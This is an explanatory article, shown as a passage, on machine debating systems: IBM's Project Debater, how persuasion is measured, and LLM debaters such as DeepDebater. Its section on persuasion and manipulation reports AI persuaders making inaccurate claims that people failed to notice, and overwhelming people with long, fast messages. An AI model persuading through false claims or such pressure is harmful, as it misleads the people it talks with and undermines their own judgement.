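# Machine debating systems and how they persuade people with retrieved evidence

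## What a debating machine does and how persuasion is measured

A debating machine is a computer system that argues for or against a proposition on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether a government should subsidize preschool. Debating machines are part of computational argumentation, the branch of computer science concerned with analysing and producing arguments. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Bar-Haim, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "debating technologies" for tools in this field whose direct purpose is "to enhance, support, and engage with human debating".

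In 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued against a champion human debater before a live audience. It was the first system able to take part in a full debate with an expert. Since then, researchers have turned mostly to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write by predicting the next word. They have also moved from the stage to private text conversations. They now measure success differently too, which is one reason results in this field can look contradictory when they aren't.

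### From motion to rebuttal

Debaters call the proposition the motion and a speaker's side, for or against, the stance. A debating machine must first work out the motion's topic and what its supporters would be arguing for. In "We should subsidize preschool", the topic is preschool and the proposed action is subsidizing it. Many true sentences about preschool are irrelevant to whether it should be subsidized.

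The next task is to find material. Project Debater, described in full in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), searches for claims and evidence. A claim is a short statement with a clear stance on the motion. Evidence is a sentence that supports or contests the motion and gives some indication of whether a claim is true, such as a study's result or an expert's testimony. Finding both automatically in a large body of text is called argument mining, and it is harder than searching by topic. In her part of the slides for *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021), Liat Ein-Dor of IBM illustrates the difficulty with the motion that blood donation should be mandatory. One sentence reports a study in which blood donors had an 88 percent lower risk of heart attack and stroke. Another reports that students give about 80 percent of the blood collected in one country.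 Both sentences contain a statistic about blood donors, but only the first gives a reason to vote for the motion.

Then the system must sort what it has found by stance. A mistake here is worse than a dull sentence, because the machine ends up arguing for the other side. Ein-Dor's colleague Roy Bar-Haim works through an example in the same slides. The motion is "We should embrace the free market", and the claim is that government intervention is important for safeguarding against monopolies. The claim sounds approving, so a program that merely counted positive words would file it in favour. The method in the slides goes through these steps:

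1. Find what each sentence is about. The motion is about the free market, the claim about government intervention.
2. Find the attitude to each. Both are positive, so each scores +1.
3. Decide whether the two targets go together (+1) or pull against each other (−1). Here they pull against each other.
4. Multiply: (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1. The claim is against the motion.

After sorting the material, the machine builds a speech or a reply by removing near-duplicates, grouping what remains by theme, choosing the strongest items and putting them in an order that a listener can follow. In a live exchange, it must also work out which arguments the opponent made, and if the debate is spoken, it must first turn the speech into text. Slonim and his co-authors made this manageable by having the system list in advance the claims that the other side was likely to use, then check the opponent's speech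 for each of them.

Rebuttal comes last. It is a separate skill from having good material, because a paragraph can argue effectively against the opponent's side without answering the point the opponent just made.

A modern language model can do all of these tasks in one step, taking the motion and the latest message and producing a finished reply. It still performs the tasks, but without a separate output for each. An engineer could read Project Debater's list of mined evidence and spot a sentence that supported the wrong side, whereas with a single model the engineer often has only the reply to inspect.

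### Speeches, debates and conversations

People use "debate" to describe three different situations, and a system that does well in one may be bad at the others.

The simplest format for a debating machine is a speech to an audience. The system prepares and delivers a finished text, and nobody answers, so it doesn't have to follow or rebut an opponent.

In a debate before an audience, the two speakers are trying to persuade the audience, not each other. A machine in this setting has to answer its opponent's objections, which may not be the ones that bother the audience, and every listener also hears a prepared case for the other side.

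In a conversation, the person to be persuaded (the persuadee) is the one who replies to the persuader. The persuader learns what that person thinks and can respond to it directly. Usually nobody else argues the other side, and the persuadee hasn't prepared. Most recent experiments use this setting. In the contest between AI systems and human experts reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the persuader and one persuadee exchanged typed messages, with a median of six turns over 14 minutes.

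The format changes the size of the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared having a conversation with a model to reading a 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and 52 percent more persuasive for its successor GPT-4.5. So success in text chat is weak evidence of how a system would do on stage against a trained opponent, and a system that does poorly on stage could still have a strong effect in chat.

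### Retrieval and recall

A debating machine can get its facts through retrieval. It turns the motion, or the persuadee's last message, into a search query, runs the query over a stored collection or the web, ranks the results, and uses the best passages. Older systems such as Project Debater placed the sentences they found more or less directly into a speech. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the passages along with its instructions and uses the passages to write its own text.

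The other way is recall. Training on text adjusts the billions of numbers inside a language model, which can then produce facts from that text without looking them up in a stored document. A recalled figure may be right, slightly garbled or invented, and readers can't tell which from the wording. Recall also can't supply facts about events that happened after the training data ends.

Retrieval provides a passage that someone can check, but it doesn't guarantee that the passage is true or that the model reports it faithfully. *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (2024) presents PersuaBot, a chatbot that looks up facts and drops claims it can't support. An earlier method also removed unsupported claims, but it then made up new ones when it wrote a persuasive reply. PersuaBot instead builds new claims from other facts it has found, and it had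 the highest share of correct answers in all of the tests.

Most persuasion experiments test how models argue from what they learned in training rather than from evidence they look up. The 2025 study of 19 language models describes the prompts and extra training its persuaders received, but no search tool. It used a model with web search only afterwards, to check the persuaders' claims. The 2026 study of a contest with human experts describes its AI persuaders in much the same way, and it also used web search for fact-checking.

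Most of the evidence concerns models that supplied their own facts, so it does not show whether access to sources would make them more persuasive or only more accurate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, however, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave participants a chatbot with web search for everyday use. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an experiment on election campaigns, also describes a system that combined GPT-4o with the search service Perplexity to keep its answers up to date.

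### Four measures of success

The oldest measure is a rating of a speech. Slonim and his co-authors asked people to read opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them, and to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Ratings are easy to collect and allow comparisons across dozens of motions. But they measure how good readers think a speech is, and a reader can give a speech a 5 without changing their opinion on the topic.

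A judge can also name a winner. The judge may be a person, a panel or a language model, called an AI judge. A win shows which of two speakers did better, but not by how much. Debate judges are also supposed to set their own opinions aside and decide who argued better, so a verdict doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

When the audience votes before and after a debate, people report their own opinions, and the speaker who wins over more of them wins the debate. Slonim and colleagues used this rule for live debates and acknowledge its weaknesses. Before the 2019 preschool debate, 79 percent of the audience favoured subsidies and 13 percent opposed them, so the speaker in favour could gain at most 21 points, while the speaker against could gain 87. The vote also doesn't record a shift from firm opposition to mild doubt. Because everyone heard both speakers, the result shows only how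 persuasive they were relative to each other.

Recent findings are mostly based on how much people's attitudes change compared with a control group's. People rate their agreement with a motion from 0 to 100, then rate it again later. In between, they are randomly assigned either to talk with a persuader or to join the control group, which has some other conversation or none. Here is an invented example with the motion "The city should make its buses free".

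| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (persuader) | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Ben (persuader) | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Cleo (persuader) | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| **Average, persuader** | **40** | **52** | **+12** |
| Dev (control) | 25 | 27 | +2 |
| Eva (control) | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Finn (control) | 55 | 58 | +3 |
| **Average, control** | **40** | **43** | **+3** |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, 52 − 43 = 9 percentage points. This is smaller than the 12-point rise among Ana, Ben and Cleo because the control group's average also rose, by 3 points, without anyone arguing with them. Answering the question once may have made people think about it, or bus fares may have been in the news that week. Whatever the cause, it presumably affected Ana, Ben and Cleo too.

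A real study needs hundreds or thousands of people, because with three in each group one odd answer can change the result a lot. Chance will still leave the groups with slightly different starting averages, so researchers usually adjust for each person's first answer. Many also have the control group chat with a machine, so that every group has that experience. In the 2026 contest, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Velez and colleagues had their control group discuss impressions of autumn.

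An effect of 9 points does not mean that 9 people in 100 switched sides. Nobody did in the example, where Ben ended up exactly undecided and Cleo had agreed from the start. The reported number also depends on the unit. Velez and colleagues report the effect of one openly persuasive conversation as 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points once they reduced a policy question to support or no support. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which unit each one uses.

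This is the best of the four measures of whether an argument changed someone's view, but it has limits. People may adjust their second answer toward what they think the researchers want, and a control group that never heard the argument won't reveal this. People's reported views may also predict their behaviour poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition, were uncorrelated. Velez and colleagues also point out that nearly all such experiments pay people to discuss an assigned topic. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a persuasive conversation given that one takes place.

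Researchers also disagree about which outcomes count as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies whose outcomes included attitude change, compliance rates, and how effective people thought a message was. The last of these is equivalent to rating a speech.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of the four measures shows how a persuader got its result. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation. He describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues instead treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive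 Generative AI* (2024). They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, in their account, exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making.

According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it for themselves. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more emphasis on concealment, since manipulation often hides the influencer's goal.

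None of these tests draws a clear line, even in theory. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the popular idea that manipulation is influence that bypasses rational thought. This test misses peer pressure and charm, which can be manipulative without bypassing rational thought. It would also wrongly count taking someone's word for something as manipulation, because doing so often involves no conscious reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

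The problem is worse in experimental data, where Ana's move from 20 to 35 gets the same score whether she weighed a sound study or believed a made-up one. A false statistic even looks like a reason she can inspect, but she has little means of checking it during a chat. Asking her afterwards doesn't help much. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the persuadee's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

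Intention is no easier to determine. Many philosophers hold that a manipulator must intend to manipulate, but it is unclear what intent would mean for a language model instructed to be persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question by defining manipulation by an output's likely effect on the reader.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, fast messages of their AI persuaders may have left people less chance to evaluate the claims and argue back. This can be a concern even if every claim is accurate and a good reason. A 0–100 scale doesn't measure whether a person who receives dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour has really had the chance to reject any.

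## Project Debater: a system assembled from mined newspaper evidence

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming for it to debate a human champion on stage. Slonim and colleagues published the full design in *Nature* in 2021. They explained that a single model able to run a whole debate had seemed implausible, so they broke the job into smaller tasks and worked on them in parallel. Some of these tasks had attracted little research before. The team proposed the tasks of finding claims and evidence relevant to a given motion, and other laboratories then took them up.

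Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and could then speak for up to ten minutes in total, with up to four for an opening speech, four for a second speech and two for a closing statement. The motion "We should subsidize preschool", which IBM used in the live debate of February 2019, is a convenient example to follow through the system. It had never appeared in the training data, but it wasn't chosen at random. According to a 2021 tutorial by Slonim and his co-workers, IBM picked it from the test motions after assessing the chances of a meaningful debate.

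The speeches drew on a newspaper archive and a knowledge base of general arguments that people had written or edited. A rebuttal module responded to the opponent's speech, and a construction module turned everything into text for a synthetic voice.

### Mining ten billion sentences

The archive held about 400 million newspaper and journal articles, or nearly 10 billion sentences. No neural network of the time could process that much text in 15 minutes, so IBM did much of the work before the system received a motion. Software split the articles into sentences and indexed each one by its words, the people and organisations it named, and the Wikipedia articles that matched its terms. The Wikipedia links allow a search for "physical punishment" to also find "physical discipline". IBM had to build its own linking tool, which processed the archive in 40 hours. An existing tool would have needed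 22 days.

Once it received the motion, the system searched directly for sentences instead of first finding relevant articles. Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Corpus Wide Argument Mining*, argue that this finds evidence in articles mainly about other subjects. A good sentence on preschool might appear in a story about crime or a city budget. Their queries specify kinds of words in a fixed order, with gaps allowed. One query for studies looks for a research word, then "that", then the topic, then a positive or negative word. For gambling, it found a sentence in which university research "warns that gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm".

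The system ran its most productive queries first and stopped at 12,000 sentences for each of two types of evidence, studies and expert testimony. About three in ten of these sentences were real evidence. A neural network then scored and ranked all the retrieved sentences. With the best network, an average of 95 percent of the top 40 sentences per motion were correct across 100 motions new to the system. A 2014 system that searched Wikipedia for claims reached 19 percent in its top 50.

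Much of the improvement came from the way Ein-Dor and colleagues gathered training examples. Evidence is so rare that most sentences picked at random for labelling would contain none. The team instead trained a crude classifier, paid people to label the sentences it ranked highest, and retrained it on those labels. They repeated this until they had 198,457 labelled sentences, a third of which were evidence. The process also gave the network plenty of near misses to learn from. For the motion that force-feeding should be banned, a medical association's warning about prisoners' health counts as evidence, while a report that senators are trying to "force-feed" an unpopular health-care repeal is a near miss.

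The system then classified the stance of each piece of evidence, meaning which side of the debate it supported. Reports of studies are hard to classify because the words around a finding can reverse its meaning. In "A study found no evidence that violent games caused aggression", the phrase "violent games caused aggression" counts against violent games, but "found no evidence" reverses it. The 2019 system used rules to separate the two parts before scoring them. It also ran two sentiment analysers, one neural and one built on word lists, and kept a piece of evidence only if they agreed. Slonim and his co-workers report that, when the system classified 90 percent of the cases, it put 95 percent of claims, 91 percent of study evidence and 90 percent of expert evidence on the correct side.

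Another model then reordered the remaining evidence by how convincing people would find it. For a motion to abandon AI, it ranked a *Wall Street Journal* report about productivity and jobs above a Chinese poll in which 53 percent expected AI to create jobs.

The system could also widen its search to related topics. *From Surrogacy to Adoption; From Bitcoin to Cryptocurrency* (Bar-Haim, Krieger et al., 2019) presents a method for finding them, including generalisations, examples and alternatives. An argument for a related topic sometimes supports the original one too, as an argument for early education in general would usually support preschool. In other cases it counts against the original, as an argument for a multi-party system does against a two-party system. The method lacked the common-sense knowledge to rule out some bad suggestions. IBM's own list of possible errors includes offering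 global cooling as a good alternative to global warming, and homicide as an alternative to suicide.

### Arguments written in advance

Every query required the topic to appear in the sentence, so mining missed the general principles behind a motion. For example, the best argument for subsidized preschool may be a sentence about the duties of the state that doesn't contain the word "preschool".

Competitive debaters address this problem by reusing a stock of arguments from one motion to the next. In *Argument Invention from First Principles*, Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019) built a knowledge base of such arguments by defining 37 recurring themes and writing one claim on each side of every theme. Two of the themes fit the preschool motion well. Under "Subsidies", one side claims that supporting the topic benefits society and is a good use of government money, and the other that there are better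 uses for public funds. Under "Welfare state", the claims are that the state owes its citizens social and economic security, and that state welfare makes the problem worse.

Annotators compared 689 motions with the themes and found at least one match for 87 percent of them. Automatic matching was harder. When a program could skip half of the motions, its top choice for the rest was right 86 percent of the time. This fell to 75 percent when Bilu and colleagues left out three very general themes. Slonim gave an example of the difficulty in a podcast with Amer, *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. The argument that a ban would create a black market applies to alcohol and organ sales but not to internet cookies, even though all of these motions begin with "ban".

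In the full system, each theme came with much more than two claims. IBM's writers supplied openings, closing words, quotations, jokes and replies, and Slonim told Amer that the collection had thousands of items. In the preschool debate, recorded in MPR News' *An Intelligence Squared debate* (2019), the machine asked of its opponents, "Would they prefer poor people on their doorsteps, begging for money?" This was one of its more striking lines, but it would work in almost any debate about welfare, so it probably came from this collection and was written by a person.

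### Predicting the opponent's claims

*Towards Effective Rebuttal* (Lavee, Orbach and colleagues, 2019) explains why IBM predicted the opponent's claims in advance instead of extracting them from the speech. People repeat themselves and break off when they speak, and the speech recogniser got about 7 percent of words wrong. The machine was supposed to quote a claim before answering it, so one garbled word could spoil the reply. The predicted claims were already clean text, and each had an answer attached.

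The system predicted its opponent's claims using opposing claims in the newspapers, the knowledge base and the debating website iDebate, which covered only a few of the motions. For preschool subsidies, an obvious prediction is that the money would do more good elsewhere. The system answered a mined claim with mined evidence that mentioned the same concepts and took the opposite side. For instance, it could answer the claim that telemedicine is unpleasant for patients and doctors by citing a hospital official who called it a positive experience. General claims had hand-written answers. In a cruder method, a word such as "harmful" triggered a prepared response.

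To test the predictions, Lavee and her co-authors recorded 400 speeches by expert debaters and mined an average of 12.2 opposing claims for each. Annotators judged that the speakers had made about a third of these claims but had stated only 5.6 percent explicitly. One speaker, for example, argued at length that people have a right not to vote, which implies that compulsory voting is undemocratic without saying so. The programs had trouble identifying which claims a speaker had made. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect matching scores 1, the programs that learned from examples scored no more than 0.57, and a simpler measure of word similarity scored just over 0.62.

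General claims were easier to predict. In *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal*, Orbach, Bilu and colleagues (2019) had an experienced debater write claims and answers without seeing the motions, then edited the results into 55 pairs. One claim is that the proposed policy is good for the economy, and the answer is that the economy can't be the only consideration. Each of 200 recorded speeches contained at least one of the 55 claims, usually by implication, with an average of 6.7 per speech.

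Orbach and colleagues also found that a program could do surprisingly well by choosing whichever claim speakers make most often, without looking at the speech. A rebuttal can thus seem to answer a particular speech when it is based only on what speakers usually say. IBM used a more elaborate version of these prepared rebuttals in the 2019 debate. A sample rebuttal in IBM's tutorial allows for a wrong guess by introducing the predicted claim with "I think that one of the claims made by John was".

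### From sentences to speeches

The construction module first discarded sentences that were too long or too short, had unsuitable content, or fell below a threshold on their evidence or stance scores. It then removed near-duplicates and grouped the remaining sentences by meaning. For a motion to ban trans fats, this produced groups on mental health, fertility and children's health. Each group's theme was a Wikipedia concept that appeared unusually often in it, such as "poverty", and the system used the theme to introduce the paragraph.

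Project Debater used 62 rules to rewrite sentences on the same subject from dozens of newspapers so that they fit together in a paragraph. One rule added "an economics professor at George Mason University" after the name Bryan Caplan, taking the description from the same article. Another moved a speaker's name from the end of a long quotation to the beginning, where a listener needs it.

Finally, a fixed template put everything in order. An opening speech began with a greeting, a definition of the topic, general arguments from the knowledge base and a preview of the main themes. Paragraphs of mined evidence followed, then a summary and a closing, often with a quotation. Some of the text did not depend on the evidence. Fortune (2019) quotes the greeting from the preschool debate, in which the machine told its opponent, "I suspect you have never debated a machine." IBM had scripted the greeting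 and told the audience so. Another scripted remark, for the theme of poverty, had the machine say it had "no complaints concerning my own standards of living".

Slonim and his co-authors counted how many of the words came from each source, across all the speeches for 78 motions.

| Source of the text | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% |
| Knowledge base | 27.0% |
| Canned text | 17.6% |
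| Rebuttal | 11.3% |
| Introductions to rebuttals (the opponent's claim) | 2.4% |

Project Debater's developers stress that less than 18 percent of its speech was canned text. But people also wrote or edited the text in its knowledge base. Together, these two sources supplied 44.6 percent of what it said, slightly more than the newspapers did, and some of the rebuttals were hand-written as well. Project Debater therefore selected much of its case from text people had prepared, rather than composing all of it from raw evidence.

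### How people rated it

No other system could take part in a whole debate, so the first test covered only opening speeches. For each of the 78 motions, 15 annotators rated every speech blind on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatic competitors included a program that summarised several documents, a search engine for arguments, and two systems based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. IBM had trained one of these on about 2,000 human debate speeches and the other on about 5,000 good arguments by people. The test also included speeches by expert debaters and two sets of arguments that relied on human work.

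Expert debaters scored significantly higher than Project Debater, which scored significantly higher than everything else. The most telling comparison is with one of the sets that relied on human work, in which people removed every invalid or wrong-side argument from those Project Debater had mined, and IBM simply strung the rest together. Project Debater's complete speeches still got better ratings, even though they contained errors. Readers apparently gave a good deal of credit for framing and order, which came largely from the templates and the knowledge base.

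In the second test, 20 annotators per motion read an opening speech by the machine, a human expert's speech against the motion, and a second speech by the machine intended as a reply. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the first speaker, the machine, was "exemplifying a decent performance in this debate". The average rating was above the neutral 3 for all but three of the 78 motions, and it was 4 or more for 50 of them.

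Slonim and colleagues acknowledge how partial this evaluation is. The annotators judged only two of the machine's speeches, which they read rather than heard in a live debate. The test compared the machine with two deliberately weak controls and included no human debater. One control used opening speeches from the simpler automatic systems, and the other replaced the machine's second speech with one on a different motion. Beating these controls shows that the annotators were paying attention, but it is only weak evidence of how well the machine debated.

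The human speech was also a limited test. An expert had recorded it in reply to another human's opening, so nobody was attacking what the machine had said. "Decent" is a low standard, too. The results support the claim that the system could usually produce a respectable, relevant case, but they don't show how it would have fared against an opponent who attacked its weak points.

### Short speeches and wrong turns

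Using the same 78 motions for years carried a risk that IBM had gradually tuned the system to them. The team therefore ran another evaluation on 36 separate motions and found little sign of this. It then sorted these motions by the scores of in-house annotators: 12 scored above 3.5, 11 between 3 and 3.5, and 11 below 3. (These published counts add up to 34.)

One of the clearest differences between high- and low-scoring motions was the amount of text the machine produced. High-scoring motions averaged 1,496 words in total, medium ones 1,155 and low ones 793. Mined text accounted for the largest part of the gap. The human debaters whom Orbach and his co-authors recorded averaged 833 words and punctuation marks in a single four-minute speech, so on a low-scoring motion the machine had roughly one human speech's worth of text for a whole debate.

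The strict thresholds explain much of this. A sentence had to pass several filters in a row, and each also removed some good material. Here is an invented calculation for two motions, one that newspapers cover heavily and one they rarely mention.

| Stage | Good sentences that pass | Heavily covered motion | Rarely covered motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the archive | | 400 | 50 |
| Matches a query | 50% | 200 | 25 |
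| Scores high enough as evidence | 60% | 120 | 15 |
| Scores high enough for stance | 80% | 96 | 12 |
| Passes checks on length, style and repetition | 75% | 72 | 9 |

Each filter looks mild on its own, but only 18 percent of the good sentences pass all four. At 25 words each, 72 sentences come to 1,800 words, more than a debate needs, while nine come to 225 words, about a minute and a half of speech.

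IBM had good reason to keep the filters strict. As Ein-Dor and her co-authors point out, if each argument has a 90 percent chance of being right, a speaker who uses three of them has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one wrong. Even at 95 percent, a speaker who uses 20 has a 64 percent chance, if the errors are independent. Looser thresholds would have lengthened the thin speeches but added errors to all of them. This is also relevant to the choice of the preschool motion, because picking motions for a good chance of a meaningful debate would tend to exclude those on which the machine had little to say.

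Small errors appeared in almost every debate, including the highly rated ones. The machine put an argument on the wrong side, went off topic, or used a sentence that made no sense outside its original article. Some mistakes came from the templates. One line in the knowledge base said that people enjoy the topic, so we should fix it rather than eliminate it. This works for gambling but, as IBM's tutorial shows, not for assisted suicide. Sentences mined from the archive could also cause problems. One called malaria a virus, and another used the word "scientists" sarcastically.

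Errors that affected a whole speech occurred only in the low-scoring group. For one motion, the system chose the wrong themes from the knowledge base and filled the speeches with irrelevant principles. On "We should increase the use of artificial insemination", it included arguments about livestock. On "We should not subsidize athletes", it listed how sport damages athletes' health and only partly addressed whether the public should pay them. Each of those sentences could pass every filter because it was on topic and argued for something, and no component checked what the debate as a whole was about.

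### The "comfort zone" argument

Slonim and his co-authors ended their 2021 paper with an argument about why debate had resisted AI when chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* had not. Games, they wrote, lie in the "comfort zone" of AI, for four reasons:

- **A clear winner.** A program can learn by trial and error, because it finds out whether it won.
- **Well-defined moves.** A program can list the possible moves and often put a value on each.
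- **Freedom of tactics.** A winning move works even if no human understands it.
- **Plentiful data.** Many of the game-playing systems learned from large amounts of structured data, such as records of complete games.

Debate, in their view, has none of these. People often disagree about who won, nobody can list everything a speaker might say next, and a human audience has to be able to follow the argument. There were also too few recorded debates to train a system on. They concluded that debate was a territory "where humans still prevail".

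This was a fair description in 2021. IBM had tried a language model trained on debate speeches, the obvious alternative, and it was rated below Project Debater. But language models have since removed the objection about data, because they learn to argue from ordinary text and don't need an archive of debates. Listing every possible move is still difficult, but that no longer matters much, because a language model can write a good reply without considering all the others.

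The team's doubts about using a single model have held up least well. In *Nature*, the team still presumed that debate was "not readily amenable to a single end-to-end solution". Four years later, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gave language models a page of instructions for an opening speech. Under these instructions, the model makes two or three claims, supports each with either "evidence" or "principle", and ties them together at the end. IBM had built its mining system and its knowledge base to provide those two kinds of support.

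There is still no agreed way to score a debate and determine a clear winner. Developers can partly get around this by training a model against a substitute, such as an AI judge's verdict or a measured change in people's attitudes. The system's tactics must still make sense to people, because an audience can't be won over by an argument it doesn't understand.

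## Debating systems built on language models and tested by judges

A language model can write a passable debate speech from a page of instructions, so the designers of recent systems have concentrated on giving it good material and choosing which points to make in the limited speaking time. DeepDebater searches millions of quotations collected by student debaters. R-Debater looks up speeches from past debates, and TreeDebater works out the likely replies to an argument before using it. In their developers' tests, all three won clearly, but mostly against other programs and often with a language model as the judge.

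### A library of debate cards

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which takes part in American policy debate. In this school and college contest, one team proposes a plan and the other argues against it. Speakers read out long quotations from published sources, often at great speed, and judges care more about this evidence than about delivery. Each quotation is called a card, because debaters used to cut quotations out of magazines and glue them to cards. A card has a full citation, the quoted text with the parts to read aloud highlighted, and a "tag", a short claim that the quotation is supposed to support. One tag reads "Capitalist accumulation is unsustainable, causes extinction and planetary immiseration."

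The cards come from a collection that Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenDebateEvidence*. Debate teams post their evidence online so that opponents can prepare, and the collection gathers 3,512,280 full-text documents on topics from 2014 to 2022. Many are copies of the same card used by different teams. After the researchers removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates, 692,989 remained. The hosting site Hugging Face took the collection down in late May 2026 because file names and other fields revealed debaters' names and schools. The collection returned at the end of July without those fields but with the evidence unchanged.

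DeepDebater finds cards with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain. Rare words count for more than common ones. Repeating a word helps less each time, and long passages lose points because they would contain more of any word anyway. For each query word, the usual version calculates

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

and then adds up the results. Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length in the collection. The setting k controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and b controls how much length matters. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75. IDF measures how rare the word is: ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where n of the collection's N passages contain it.

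Suppose a debater wants evidence that preschool prevents crime and searches for "preschool crime". The collection has 1,000 passages with an average length of ten words. Ten passages contain "preschool" (IDF 4.557) and 100 contain "crime" (IDF 2.299). Two of the passages, both invented, are:

- **A (10 words):** "Preschool had no effect on crime, a preschool study found."
- **B (20 words):** "Children who attended preschool were arrested far less often as young adults than similar children who had stayed at home."

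| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Length term, 1 − b + b × L / A | 1 | 1.75 |
| "preschool" | 4.557 × 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 6.27 | 4.557 × 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 2.1) = 3.23 |
| "crime" | 2.299 × 1 × 2.2 / (1 + 1.2) = 2.30 | 0 |
| **Score** | **8.57** | **3.23** |

Passage A scores far higher, although it is evidence for the other side. Passage B is what the debater needs, but it has "arrested" where the query has "crime". BM25 can't detect stance or synonyms. Project Debater had separate components for both, whereas DeepDebater relies on language models to read and sort the search results. Roush and his co-authors chose BM25 because it needs little compute and is easy to install, and they expect searching by meaning would improve the system substantially.

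### How DeepDebater builds a case

The rest of DeepDebater consists of agents, which are copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, with different instructions. One agent proposes an argument and writes search queries. The search returns cards, an agent drafts the argument in a fixed format around the best card, and a reviewer criticises the draft. The loop repeats until the reviewer approves the draft or the agents reach a set number of rounds. They may go through hundreds of cards for one argument.

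The affirmative team speaks first. Its agents choose a plan, and separate groups then look for cards showing that a problem exists, that current policy won't solve it and that the plan will. Other agents build "advantages", which are chains of cause and effect that end in a large benefit. For a preschool plan, a chain might run from more preschool places to more parents in work to faster economic growth, with a card supporting each step.

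The negative team's agents read this speech and prepare attacks. They can build a chain that ends in disaster instead of a benefit, offer a rival plan, argue that the plan falls outside the topic, object to the philosophy behind it, or attack individual cards. Six more speeches follow: one affirmative, two negative, one affirmative, one negative and one affirmative. Before each speech, the agents get the full transcript so far and can respond to anything in it. Between speeches, two agents act out short cross-examinations. People can take over any speech.

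Project Debater filled a template with whatever evidence passed its filters. DeepDebater's format is just as rigid, but its agents search for evidence to fill a particular gap in an argument, and they keep searching if the first piece they find doesn't fit.

### Twenty rounds without a live opponent

Roush and colleagues first asked five debate coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, to rate three advantages written by DeepDebater and three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, the coaches gave DeepDebater's advantages 4.32 for quality and the human-written ones 3.65. The gap was widest for faithfulness, meaning how well the tag summarised the card (4.81 against 4.05). This is the paper's strongest evidence because experts did the judging. But it covers few arguments, and the researchers drew the human ones at random from the card collection,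 so they compared DeepDebater with ordinary competitors, not the best.

DeepDebater competed in 20 simulated rounds. In ten, it attacked a human-written affirmative opening speech, and in the other ten it defended its own opening against a human-written negative speech. An AI judge, Google's Gemini, gave DeepDebater nine wins in the first set and eight in the second, or 85 percent overall. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. The bigger problem is that no live debater took part, so the people who wrote the opening speeches could not defend them when DeepDebater attacked.

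Two other AI judges read the same transcripts. Anthropic's Claude gave DeepDebater 80 percent of the rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave it 83 percent. The second figure can't come from 20 single verdicts, because each win would add five percentage points. The reported agreement between judges doesn't fit 20 single verdicts either. It is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If Gemini gave DeepDebater 17 wins and Claude gave it 16, kappa could be 0.83 or 0.48, but not the 0.75 in the paper. Perhaps the judges scored some rounds more than once.

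The paper's title calls the system "superpersuasive". None of its tests measured whether anybody changed their mind.

### Borrowing from old debates

A card gives a speaker a fact or an expert's opinion but doesn't show how to use it against a particular opponent. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrieves speeches from past debates, drawing on a store of 1,000 debates from Chinese tournaments. A language model labelled each speech with the kinds of reasoning it used, out of seven that included expert opinion, analogy, and cause and effect. The model also graded each use from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

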